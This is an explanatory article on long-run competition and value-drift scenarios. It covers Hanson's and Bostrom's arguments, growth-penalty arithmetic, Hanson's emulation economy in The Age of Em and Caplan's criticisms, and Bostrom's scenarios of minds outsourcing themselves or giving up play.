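# Long-run competition scenarios in which agents give up values for speed and growth

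## The general argument that faster growth beats kept values

Long-run competition scenarios are conjectures about futures in which agents that reproduce, copy themselves or spread through space compete for so long that their original values vanish or survive only in a small niche. The agents may be people, software minds, firms, states or whole civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, asked a mailing list whether humanity's descendants would want what people want now, or whether evolutionary pressure would change the distribution of their values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, developed this worry into scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while everything people care about disappears. Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling this outcome out, though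 he does not predict it. More recently, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) took up the same question in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*.

An agent's final values are the things it wants for their own sake, not as a means to something else. Someone who wants money only to spend more time with friends has friendship as a final value and money as a means. Value drift is a change in final values, over time or between an agent and its successors, that the original agent would not endorse. Some writers use the term more loosely. *A model of value drift*, a summary of a master's thesis in economics, counts both growth in wisdom and the erosion of values as drift. Selection is a change in the make-up of a population because some types reproduce or expand faster than others, whether or not anyone chooses it.

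A value-keeping agent uses some of its resources to make its successors share its final values, while an indifferent agent uses none. The growth penalty is how much keeping values slows an agent down compared with an indifferent rival. If the rival's holdings grow by 5% a year and the value-keeper's by 4.95%, the penalty is 1% of the rival's growth rate. Penalties in the arithmetic below are also percentages of the rival's growth rate.

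### The premises

Hanson, Bostrom and the writers who followed them put the matter in different words, but their arguments have five premises in common:

1. Agents that reproduce differ in their final values.
2. Agents pass their values on to most of their successors.
3. Keeping values intact costs growth.
4. Nobody enforces limits on growth or on the means of achieving it.
5. The competition lasts for many generations.

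Therefore indifferent agents come to dominate.

The easiest claim to accept is that values vary. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would become emulations if they could, make many copies of themselves, and happily give up leisure to make more. An emulation, or em, is a software model of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would and can be copied. He sees no way that is both practical and ethical to remove such people from the population beforehand, and he suspects that only a static society that bans experimentation and self-enhancement could stop new ones from appearing.

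Selection can raise the share of indifferent agents only if their successors are mostly indifferent too, but an indifferent agent by definition makes no effort to ensure this. Some of its descendants may start to care what their own successors want. Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, describes a type that avoids this problem. He expects that, with enough further evolution, descendants will know in the abstract that they simply value having more descendants. Selection maintains that value without any effort from the agents, because lineages that lose it shrink. Hanson has since changed his mind "somewhat". In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose stated values serve to make a good impression, and he now thinks it less likely that such a mind would openly embrace reproduction as its aim. The revision mostly concerns what descendants would profess,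 since he still thinks that somewhere inside themselves they would want long-run evolutionary impact.

Economics offers an objection to the premise that keeping values slows growth. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied which consumers survive in an economy. When markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event, survival depends on a consumer's beliefs and its discount factor, which measures how heavily it weighs the future against the present. A music lover who saves as patiently and forecasts as accurately as anybody else therefore survives, whatever the savings are finally for. When markets are incomplete, the result can fail, and what consumers enjoy can affect whether they survive. No actual economy has complete markets, and a scramble for resources that nobody owns is hardly a market at all. The premise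 therefore holds in some circumstances but not others, and much depends on how much keeping values slows growth.

Carlsmith lists several ways that keeping values could put agents at a competitive disadvantage. Agents that care what their successors value have to spend resources checking them. Agents with scruples may refuse to lie or exploit where a rival would do both, and agents that care about biological humans have to protect fragile bodies. He distinguishes this disadvantage from negative-sum races, such as an arms race in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and each builds only because the other does. Such a race wastes resources without necessarily shifting them from one kind of agent to another, and an agreement could in principle end it, since every party would gain. The growth argument concerns a disadvantage that comes from the values themselves, and a rival that wants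 only growth has no reason to sign an agreement to limit it.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi names three things that could stop competition from setting the world's direction: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that local authorities could ignore their competitors. He finds it hard to see what else would. But selection can continue under a world government. Hanson wrote in 2021 that if such a government decided who could reproduce, lineages would compete for its favour, and descendants would come from those who were good at winning it. He sees no way out except stopping or nearly stopping evolution, which he thinks is not worth doing because a static civilisation might slowly rot.

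Countries survive despite keeping practices that apparently hurt them, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which seems to count against the premise of long competition. Assadi grants this but gives two reasons to expect it not to last. First, income is now far above subsistence, which leaves room for unprofitable choices, but population growth could use up the surplus once economic growth reaches its limits. Second, technology changes so fast that no institution has time to become dominant before the conditions that favoured it disappear. If technology levelled off, selection could act for longer under the same conditions. The argument depends on technological stagnation and physical limits to growth, and Assadi does not say when either would happen.

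### Three ways for values to disappear

Assadi distinguishes changes in what actors prefer from changes in which type of actor is dominant. Values can also be lost in a third way, when an agent abandons them on purpose. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish the three.

In the simplest case, rivals with other values outgrow an agent that keeps its values, without anyone changing their mind. In Bostrom's account, people who copy themselves without restraint start as a minority and become nearly the whole population. The outcome depends on the gap in growth rates and how long it lasts.

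An agent's descendants can drift from its values even without competition. Bostrom accepts that error-correcting codes and repeated comparison with the original could make random copying errors negligible. He is much less confident that anyone could foresee the effects of growing up, learning, installing new mental abilities or combining mental parts from several sources. An agent that skips the checks may end up with descendants whose values differ from its own. Competition matters here only as a reason to skip the checks, and an agent could also skip them out of laziness.

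An agent may also give in to competition knowingly. Bostrom argues that powers that spend on worthwhile activities instead of growth would in the long run become marginal or extinct unless they dropped the policy. Some might foresee this and drop it early, so this process can happen long before the other two. A credible forecast of defeat can change an agent's conduct before any rival has outgrown it. An agent can change its conduct this way without changing its final values. Bostrom mentions agents who might survive by permanently suppressing their inclinations, and they could still act on those inclinations if the pressure lifted. Carlsmith sees pressure on the values too, since wanting power and growth for their own sake may confer an advantage, in which case power and growth gradually turn from means into ends.

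The spread of farming seems to have involved all of this at once. On Assadi's account, farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they supported larger populations and tended to win the fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Farmers outgrew some bands, which died out, while other bands gave way and took up farming. Their grandchildren grew up in villages and presumably wanted a villager's life, a change that a forager who hated the idea would have called drift.

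Value drift and faster-growing rivals therefore call for different remedies. Perfect copying would prevent much drift but would not stop a rival from growing faster. A secure border might hold off that rival, though the values of the people behind it could still drift.

### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom points out that "outcompete" can mean two things. The faster-growing type of agent may gradually take the slower type's resources until the slower type goes extinct, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. Or the slower type may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth steadily falls. Hanson means the second sense in *On Evolved Values* when he warns that people who decline the evolutionary game must accept that tendencies like theirs will become "a declining fraction of future behavior".

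Bostrom regards even a shrinking share for agents that keep their values as a disaster, because the faster-growing type would consume matter, space and sunlight that could have supported better lives. The size of the disaster depends on whether one counts shares or amounts. A civilisation that ended with a tenth of a galaxy would have a small share but far more resources than any civilisation in history. Bostrom states his goal in amounts, as maximising the total resources held by agents with worthwhile lives, or at least keeping that total above zero. He allows that other agents could be a net benefit if they enlarged the total by more than they took.

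### How fast the share falls

Let r(t) be the value-keeper's size at time t divided by the size of its indifferent rival, where size can mean members, wealth or territory. If the rival grows exponentially at rate g and the value-keeper at rate g − δ, then dividing one by the other gives

r(t) = r(0)·exp(−δt)

where δ is the difference in growth rates. Only a recurring cost enters δ and compounds. A one-off cost, such as a late start, lowers r(0) and does no further damage.

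With a 1% growth penalty, the value-keeper completes 99 doublings while its rival completes 100, so its size relative to the rival halves every 100 of the rival's doublings. The value-keeper can fall only so far behind, because growing from a single atom to the roughly 10^80 atoms of the observable universe takes about 266 doublings. The table applies this simplified arithmetic to two agents that start at the same size.

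| Growth penalty | Rival doublings that halve the value-keeper's relative size | Value-keeper's share of the total after 266 rival doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 45% |
| 1% | 100 | about 14% |
| 5% | 20 | about 0.01% |
| 10% | 10 | about one part in 10^8 |

Starting from one atom exaggerates the loss. If two powers each already control about as much matter as the Earth contains, or 10^50 atoms, only about 100 doublings remain, and a 1% penalty over those doublings cuts the share of the side that keeps its values from a half to a third. Making better use of the same atoms could add more doublings, though presumably not without limit.

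The argument usually understates how much starting positions matter. If the indifferent agents begin at a billionth of the value-keepers' size, then with a 1% penalty they need about 3,000 doublings to catch up, more than ten times the number the universe has room for. Even with a 10% penalty they need about 300. Bostrom says that a few people bent on copying themselves would eventually dominate, but faster growth could bring this about only if the penalty were very large. It may well be in his example, because he compares agents who copy themselves as often as they can with agents who would rather do other things and might forgo most of their possible growth. The same reasoning would not apply to an agent that copies itself just as eagerly but spends 1% of its effort checking the copies.

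Growth also runs out quickly. Bostrom suggests that a population of emulations might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single emulation would have more copies within nine months than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bostrom notes that expanding into space would not help for long. Even a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light gains resources at a rate that rises only with the square of time, and exponential population growth overtakes that rate. Once growth runs out, nobody can grow except by taking another's place.

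Small penalties become dangerous again in a full world. Suppose total numbers stay fixed and value-keepers leave 1% fewer successors per generation than their rivals. Their relative size then halves about every 69 generations, and after 1,000 generations it is roughly one part in 23,000 of its starting value. A penalty a tenth as large takes about ten times as long to have the same effect, and no limit on doublings stops the process early. The general argument thus needs either a large penalty during the period of growth or continued replacement after it. Bostrom's two senses of outcompeting also coincide in a full world, because a falling share of a fixed total is a falling amount.

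A faster-growing type replaces a slower one only if generations turn over and the faster type can acquire what the slower type holds. Emulations would not age, and Bostrom expects that backup copies in scattered places would make accidental death rare. If property is secure and value-keepers live within their income, they keep their holdings. Bostrom doubts that security would be perfect, but his argument here is a guess about politics and does not follow from the growth formula. Powerful indifferent agents might seize property outright or get governments to pass laws in their favour, and he expects the net flow of property to run against the value-keepers because they would be less productive.

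Agents can also switch between the two types. If a fraction m of the value-keeper's descendants become indifferent in each unit of time, r falls at a rate of at least δ + m, so value-keepers lose ground even with no growth penalty. Bostrom notes that offsetting these defections would take an equally large flow in the other direction. Conversions from indifference would keep value-keepers from disappearing. If one indifferent agent in 1,000 became a value-keeper each generation, the penalty were 1% and nobody defected, value-keepers would settle at about a tenth of the population. But they would be keeping whatever values they had when they began to care about keeping them, which need not resemble anyone's original values.

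All these figures treat δ as constant, and biology gives reason to doubt that it would be. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a workshop talk, points out that plankton compete severely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single super-plankton has eliminated the rest. It attributes this to frequency-dependent selection, because as one type becomes common, other types gain more by evolving to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Limited energy budgets also help preserve variety, since an organism cannot be best at everything. In the formula, δ would fall towards zero as indifferent agents multiplied, and r would level off above zero. Carlsmith likewise doubts that competitiveness forms a single ranking, because A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. The plankton example shows that many types can survive hard competition, but it gives no assurance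 about which ones will, and most species that have ever lived are extinct.

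## Digital minds that copy themselves and the emulation economy

In a full world, even a small disadvantage in growth is dangerous, and minds that copy like software could fill a world within months and then keep replacing one another. Hanson described this scenario in a 1994 essay and a 2016 book. He starts from Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that when population can grow faster than output, income per person falls to subsistence, where it barely covers the cost of staying alive. A population that grows to this point is called Malthusian.

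Income per person has risen for two centuries, so a modern Malthusian has to explain why copied minds would fare worse than people have.

### Why people today live above subsistence

Bostrom argues that humans are out of evolutionary equilibrium. Natural selection gave people desires that led to many descendants in the distant past, but conditions have since changed faster than those desires. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and social organisation stayed as they are now, Bostrom expects that people would come to want descendants for their own sake, develop an instinctive aversion to birth control, or adopt a culture that favours large families. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose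 women have nine children on average.

Biology also limits population growth. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs roughly a decade and a half to mature. Average income has risen only because output has grown faster than the slowly reproducing human population. A copied mind needs no childhood because it starts with everything the original knows.

Hanson thinks the good times would end even without copying, though slowly. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that if income doubled only once a century, a million years would multiply it by 10^3000, which he does not believe the 10^70 atoms of our galaxy could support. At that pace income would grow by a factor of 10^70 in about 23,000 years. In the *Introduction* and opening chapters of his later book, he argues against the idea that each atom could yield ever more value,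 because virtual worlds could grow more detailed without limit but creatures like humans could enjoy only so much of the extra detail. Once growth stops, groups that keep having large families will outgrow the economy, and he names Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons as already growing unusually fast. Unless strong central controls prevent it, income then falls towards subsistence. He calls the present a dream time because wealth cushions people who act on false beliefs or hold values that leave them with fewer descendants.

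The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and the process has unlimited time, but he objects to assuming those premises. The population premise has looked weak for humans because the rich choose small families, but copying minds would make it much stronger. The economist Bryan Caplan, who attacked much of Hanson's book, nonetheless wrote on Econlib that the Malthusian model has failed for centuries with biological humans and would finally apply once minds could be software.

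### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who is already an emulation, or "upload" as he then called it. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she has no strong feelings about having a double. The original would keep her spouse, job and paintings, while the copy would start with only her mind and training. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages and the interest on any money it starts with would cover some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow money to buy its own computer, as long as its wages would cover the repayments too. So there is some lowest income at which she would accept another copy.

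Other lawyers may refuse, but if even a few accept and nobody stops them, they keep copying themselves until pay for contract work falls to about the lowest wage any of them will take. Many of the lawyers who refused lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of those working may be copies of one woman. Pay here is measured per finished contract, so a fast worker who charges more by the hour can still undercut a slow one. If no emulation has learned a trade, willing copies can borrow money, train, and enter it as soon as the going wage covers the cost.

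Hanson admits that early emulations would lack ordinary bodies, that employers would need time to absorb new workers, and that a large family of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work. These obstacles would delay the fall in wages and might limit it in some trades.

A worked example shows how fast the fall could be. Suppose that the number of emulations doubles every week and output doubles every four weeks. After four weeks there are sixteen times as many emulations and twice as much output, so income per head has fallen to an eighth of its starting level. If income per head began at a thousand times the cost of running one emulation, that surplus is gone in about 13 weeks. In general, if population doubles in time T_N and output in time T_Y, income per head after time t is

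y(t) = y(0)·2^(t/T_Y − t/T_N)

The table keeps the weekly doubling of population and varies the growth of output.

| Output doubles every | Income per head halves every | A thousandfold surplus lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.0 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1 year | 1.0 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 1 week | never | indefinitely |

Unless output grows nearly as fast as population, faster growth makes a surplus last only slightly longer. A larger initial surplus also helps little, since a millionfold surplus lasts only twice as long as a thousandfold one. Bostrom concludes that a programme that guaranteed emulations a minimum income and let them copy freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. In the four-week case, a guarantee that cost 0.1% of output at the start would cost all of it after the same 13 weeks.

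The example assumes that factories can double the stock of suitable computers every week. Hanson says that the population could grow only as fast as factories made new brains and bodies and somebody paid for them. If factories fell behind, computers would become scarce, their rents would rise, and emulations competing for them would hand over more of their pay to the owners. The market therefore sets an emulation's subsistence cost, and a copy would keep little beyond it whether it was high or low.

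Wages stop falling when almost no capable emulation thinks it worthwhile to copy itself at the current wage. Hanson thinks that present-day values would stop wages from falling very far, because few people who would make productive emulations would work for bare subsistence. Without that limit, wages would fall until a lower standard of living would reduce a worker's output so much that it no longer covered the worker's costs. He expects values to change and wages to fall as a result, so the economic argument depends on a claim about how selection changes values.

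### The world of *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes the economy he thinks would follow if engineers could emulate brains cheaply well before they could write other software with human-level abilities. He expects the first emulations, or "ems", within about a century. He takes the technology as given and applies standard results from physics, economics and the social sciences, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation. He presents the result as a baseline from which others can work out variations.

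Most ems would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. In 1994 he thought billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every job. He compares the people chosen for copying to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, all of them focused workaholics who love their jobs.

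He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. Most premiums for talent would disappear because a gifted em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost more. Ems would work half or more of their waking hours, perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. But they would not go hungry or fall ill, and most would work and play in comfortable virtual surroundings.

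An em could start the working day by splitting off a "spur", a copy that does a task lasting perhaps an hour and then either ends or retires, after which it runs much more slowly and cheaply. Hanson expects most ems at any moment to be spurs. He thinks they would see the end of a spur as a choice about what to remember rather than as death.

The typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. The economy would double about every month, and the era might last only a year or two before something stranger followed. Hanson writes that this period might seem like several millennia to typical ems, though at a thousandfold speed it would seem like only one or two. A month between doublings would feel like about 83 years, so economic growth would seem slow to ems.

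Hanson gives two arguments for the monthly figure. He notes that a special 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the machine could copy itself in about five weeks. He also extrapolates from history. By his estimate, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. A similar jump in growth rate would bring the next doubling time to between three and twelve weeks, and in the book he gives a range of a week to a month. He calls such predictions fantastic and says they come from poorly understood regularities in a few data points.

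Caplan finds the estimate wildly implausible. In ten criticisms on Econlib, he points to zoning, scarce natural resources and crucial tasks that ems might do badly, any of which could hold growth back. In a shorter summary there, he says that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month. His objection weakens the predictions that the em era will be brief and enormously wealthy. It gives much less reason to doubt that wages will fall to subsistence, because slower output growth brings subsistence sooner unless the same bottlenecks also slow copying.

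### Whether poverty changes values

Low income does not by itself change what anyone wants. A poor mind may still love music but hear less of it. Poverty leads to new values only if minds differ in what they want, copies inherit the difference, and the minds whose values make them earn more are copied more. Hanson's history supports the distinction, since he holds that foragers and farmers both lived near subsistence, yet he describes foragers as playful and sharing their food, and farmers as valuing property, conformity and self-control.

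He also describes a mechanism that needs no selection. He thinks foragers have values like those of rich liberals today, and poor farmers have values like those of poor conservatives, because poverty makes people more responsive to social pressure. He therefore expects ems to become more like farmers as they get poorer and to value honour, order, religion and work more, though their attitudes to sex would stay closer to those of foragers. The shift might reverse if incomes rose again. Caplan doubts the premise, saying that income has almost no overall correlation with conservatism because rich people and societies tend to be more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones.

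Copying passes on values exactly, so selection has no differences in values to act on within a clan until the copies diverge. Hanson suggests that they might diverge because they want to be different from each other. He says that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart, and thinks that an emulation in a family of a million would try even harder to be different, including in its values.

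Most of the change might come before clans of copies start competing, when somebody decides whom to scan and copy. Choosing a thousand people out of eight billion means taking one in eight million, which is far stronger selection than later competition among clans is likely to produce. Differences in growth rate alone could not add much in so short an era. If clans doubled every month for two years, one that grew 1% more slowly would lose only about 15% of its relative size. Replacement would work much faster, because employers could fill every opening with copies of the better worker without waiting for the better clan to outgrow the worse one.

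Lenders could speed this up further. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay a loan. He also mentions that someone might try drugs or even torture on an emulation, restarting from the same point until it worked. He does not recommend this, and he suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

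Hanson expects competition to favour, at first, capable people who will work for little and who value life even when it is hard. Over many rounds of copying, he expects selection to favour whatever values give a lineage the highest long-run financial return on its investments, which include copies, skills and leisure. Emulations too reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground. Those that made too many copies because they liked having doubles would multiply for a while, then lose out too, since poor investments in copies would leave them less money for later investments. Leisure that made workers more productive would survive, while "frills" that did not pay for themselves would disappear.

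Attitudes to death and risk would change too. Suppose making a copy costs one unit of wealth, and the copy has a one in ten chance of earning 20 units. A lineage that spends 1,000 units on a thousand copies can expect 2,000 back, even though about nine in ten of the copies will run out of money and lose their hardware. Minds would accept such ventures if they regarded a copy's failure as no worse than forgetting a drunken party, but would decline them if they regarded it as death. In a footnote, Hanson adds that competition would favour values roughly logarithmic in the returns of any short period. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a lineage with such values would gamble freely with single copies but never stake everything it had.

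In the 2016 book he says ems would tend to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, religious and married, and less neurotic than people are now, because he thinks these traits go with high productivity. How the workers would feel about their lives is harder to infer. Assadi says competing digital minds might evolve either more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. If both led to the same output, selection for earnings would favor neither.

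### Owners of capital and limits on copying

Falling wages matter less to people who can live on investments. Hanson argued in 1994 that if ordinary people owned shares in many kinds of firm, including those that lent money to emulations, most would gain more from their investments than they lost in pay. An emulation could also live on its capital if it refused to copy itself, perhaps for as long as its civilisation lasted. Because these owners would not depend on an employer, they could keep whatever values they liked.

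In his 2016 book, Hanson expects total human wealth to rise fast while the human fraction of all wealth falls. If human holdings doubled every two months and the whole economy doubled every month, after a year humans would be 64 times richer but their share would be a sixty-fourth of its original size. Hanson tells readers who do not want to become highly copied emulations to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Caplan objects to the word "marginalized". If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of today's assets, he says, nobody would call them marginal, however few of them had jobs. He expects biological humans to be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. Caplan's view requires humans to hold most of the capital, whereas Hanson's allows others to accumulate it.

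People with nothing but their labour would need help, and Hanson preferred taxing emulations and copies to banning them. He conceded that this would take money from poor copies and give it to people who were richer per head. He also thought politicians might well fail to identify the losers.

Human owners would also need to keep their property from being seized. Hanson compares humans in the em era to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill, partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial systems that workers themselves rely on. In 1994 he argued that emulations should live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. Caplan replies that ems would have far more time to change their minds. He estimates that if each em generation had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance would be around 40%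 in a single human year.

That figure assumes about a hundred em generations a year, or ten subjective years for each at the typical speed. The risk is about 18% with generations of 25 years, and about 5% if a generation is a century-long career. Caplan gives no evidence for the 0.5%, and holding it constant ignores the possibility that a habit of respecting property might grow stronger with time. But even the lowest of these figures is high for a single year, and humans in Hanson's scenario do have to wait a very long time as ems experience it.

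Governments might restrict copying, and Hanson includes laws against it among the variations on his main scenario. But he argues that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop emulations anyway, and that even a world government might miss secret copying unless its surveillance was very strong. A commenter on the 2009 post replied that those in charge would restrict reproduction wherever it threatened them, leaving some regions crowded and others not. Either outcome depends on political coordination, which can't be predicted from how fast emulations can copy themselves.

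People can refuse to be copied, but refusal by most of them would not keep wages up, because copies of a few willing workers can fill every vacancy. Hanson's argument assumes that enough ems are willing and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. He states both conditions in a passage of the book that Caplan quotes. Organising seems less far-fetched for ems than for human workers, since one clan might supply most of the labour in a trade. Hanson wrote in 1994 that some families might centralise decisions about how many copies to make in order to control prices. A clan could hold its price only until another clan learned the trade, so the case for subsistence wages is weaker when fewer clans can do the work. An agreement among a thousand competing clans looks hard to keep.

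### Docile minds or driven ones

In his most damaging criticism, Caplan accepts that only a tiny handpicked group would be copied, but asks why employers would not choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he argues, most of Hanson's details about ems' loves, religion and politics would be roughly the opposite of the truth, because Hanson keeps arguing from how people in general behave. According to Hanson's post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan thought that at least 90% of the details would be wrong if employers copied such people and treated them as slaves.

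Caplan later gave his reasons on his blog, Bet On It. He argued that most people, and so most legal systems, would not regard ems as human, and that humans would at first control which brains were copied and the circumstances in which the copies awoke. In his view, law and morals aside, employers refrain from treating workers as slaves only because they do not know what each worker can do. An employer of ems could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then demand the same performance from all the rest. In *Robin's Turing Test* he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend resources on frightening them.

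Hanson replied that the docility of ems does not matter much for most of his book. He also reviewed the history of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he recalls concluding from that review that he could find no rationale for Caplan's claim that all ems would be slaves, and still less for the claim that they would lack human-like personalities. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) answered that some statements in the review were wrong and others open to dispute. He challenged, for example, the statement that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common.

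Hanson has a better argument in the book, which is that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning ems. An owner gains the difference between what a slave produces and what it costs to run, and competition would already have pushed a free em's wage close to its running cost. But the profit depends heavily on the remaining gap. If wages were 10% above running costs, the owner's profit would be only a tenth of the running cost. At the top of Hanson's range, where wages are four times running costs, it would be three times the running cost. Caplan's scenario is therefore most plausible early on, when wages are still high and human buyers do the choosing.

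Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether pain motivates skilled workers. Hanson observes that employers in advanced industries almost never use it and infers that it does not work well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, so their practice isn't evidence about workers who cannot quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb while fearing execution if they failed. The example shows that terrified people can do skilled work, but not that they would outperform willing people who love their jobs.

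Caplan and Hanson agree that copying would favour productive minds, but disagree about which personality is most productive. Obedience might suffice for routine tasks whose output is easy to check. Hanson's list of medallists and heads of state seems a better guide for jobs that involve judgement, rivalry or leadership, and such people are seldom docile. An em economy would presumably have work for both types. But neither expects the copies to resemble a random sample of humanity, so the values of most people alive today would be rare under either forecast.

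The blogger Scott Alexander also reviewed the book at length in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's claims about what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change. He says they disagree on two side questions, including how likely that change is.

### How long copied minds would stay human

Hanson argues that ems would keep many human traits mainly because nobody would know how to remove them. Engineers could emulate a brain by modelling its small parts while understanding little of its larger organisation, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing why it works. They could make limited tweaks and might expand or shrink particular brain regions. But Hanson thinks the brain's complexity makes ems unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely. He expects some inclinations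 to weaken instead, such as those toward art, sex or parenting. The most entrenched features would last longest: those that support social life, embody standards that minds share, or are common to humans and most other mammals.

Emulations might go on wanting children but almost never have any. In 1994 Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change in emulations, but he also expected children to be a poor investment when a trained adult could be copied immediately.

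How long this protection lasts depends on how hard minds are to understand. Bayesian Investor's 2016 reviewer of *The Age of Em* considered the assumptions about this among the most uncertain in the book. Tom West, commenting on Caplan's ten criticisms, could not imagine anyone emulating a whole brain without learning vastly more about how its parts work, and noted that engineers would have endless copies to experiment on. He suggested that they might keep the intellect and remove self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed while leaving the rest working.

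That reply describes present knowledge, which ems could extend. Em neuroscientists running at a thousand times human speed could do a thousand years of research each calendar year, with as many test subjects as they could afford to run. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the era of emulations would end once people could substantially modify brains, merge separate copies or split off partial minds, and that he found it particularly hard to see past that point.

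## Whether competition strips minds of what people value

Hanson's forecast ends when people can split off partial minds, and Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two scenarios for what might happen after that. In one, competing minds outsource so many of their mental functions that no conscious mind remains. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up play, love and art because these give no competitive advantage.

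### Minds that outsource themselves

Bostrom imagines that neuroscientists learn to isolate modules, the parts of an emulated mind that do particular jobs, and to connect them with modules from other minds. An emulation then need not be good at arithmetic, because it can buy time on an arithmetic module to do its accounts. It can hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to scan its goals and manage its life and assets. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes their makers to standardise. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking, like people who grow their own vegetables for pleasure, are less efficient, and over time their rivals displace them.

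Bostrom mentions the economics of the firm as relevant background. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm does a job itself when arranging it through the market would cost more, and the same comparison applies to a mind. Let h be the cost of doing a mental task in one's own head, p the price a module charges for it, and t the cost of explaining the task and fitting the answer back into one's other thoughts. Outsourcing pays when

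p + t < h

Specialisation lowers what a module charges (p), and standardisation lowers the effort of handing work over to it (t). If an emulation's accounts take it 10 units of effort and a module charges the equivalent of 1, outsourcing saves effort unless the handover takes 9 or more. Deciding whether to forgive a friend would be much harder to hand over, because the module would need to know most of what the emulation knows about the friend.

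The scenario therefore assumes that t can become small for nearly every mental function. Bostrom concedes that it might not, because a mathematics module may have to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module. In that case, the most efficient unit could be a bundle about as capable as a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human-like minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and engineers who could copy modules at will and send high-bandwidth signals between them would have other options.

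The argument that competition would strip minds of what people value also assumes that human-like minds have no niche. Bostrom thinks there might be niches for single modules, for vast colonies of modules, and for structures as complex as a human mind but organised quite differently. If even one kind of work suited whole human-like minds best, some of them would survive, though perhaps not many.

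Consciousness could survive in the modules or in the colonies they form, but Bostrom doubts that it must. He compares colonies with corporations and states, which contain conscious people but which most of us assume are not conscious themselves. We dissolve them without regret when they no longer serve anybody. If nothing that survived were conscious, a society could be more intelligent and complex than any today and yet, in a sense, be uninhabited. Bostrom would consider that a catastrophe, but he does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. No accepted theory of consciousness settles whether a colony of modules would be conscious, so this step in the argument is a conjecture.

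An emulation can also outsource its work without ceasing to exist. If it enjoys music, it still wants to hear it after outsourcing its job, and an executive module that served its goals faithfully would spend resources to keep the listening part running. This spending slows growth, but if the slowdown is small, it threatens the listening part mainly in a world where no unclaimed resources remain and property is insecure.

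### Work without play

In Bostrom's all-work-and-no-fun scenario, minds may remain whole and conscious instead of being split into modules, but the fittest do nothing except intense, repetitive work that makes tiny improvements to some measure of output. Humour, games, sport, parenting and philosophy come from inclinations that helped our ancestors reproduce. Bostrom asks why anyone should be confident that such activities will remain useful.

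The scenario assumes that play lowers output overall. Human workers need rest, and Hanson expects leisure that raises productivity to survive among emulations. But copying could let many workers benefit from one period of rest. Suppose an emulation rests for eight hours and then splits off 1,000 spurs that each work for an hour. All the spurs start rested, and leisure takes up less than 1% of the total time.

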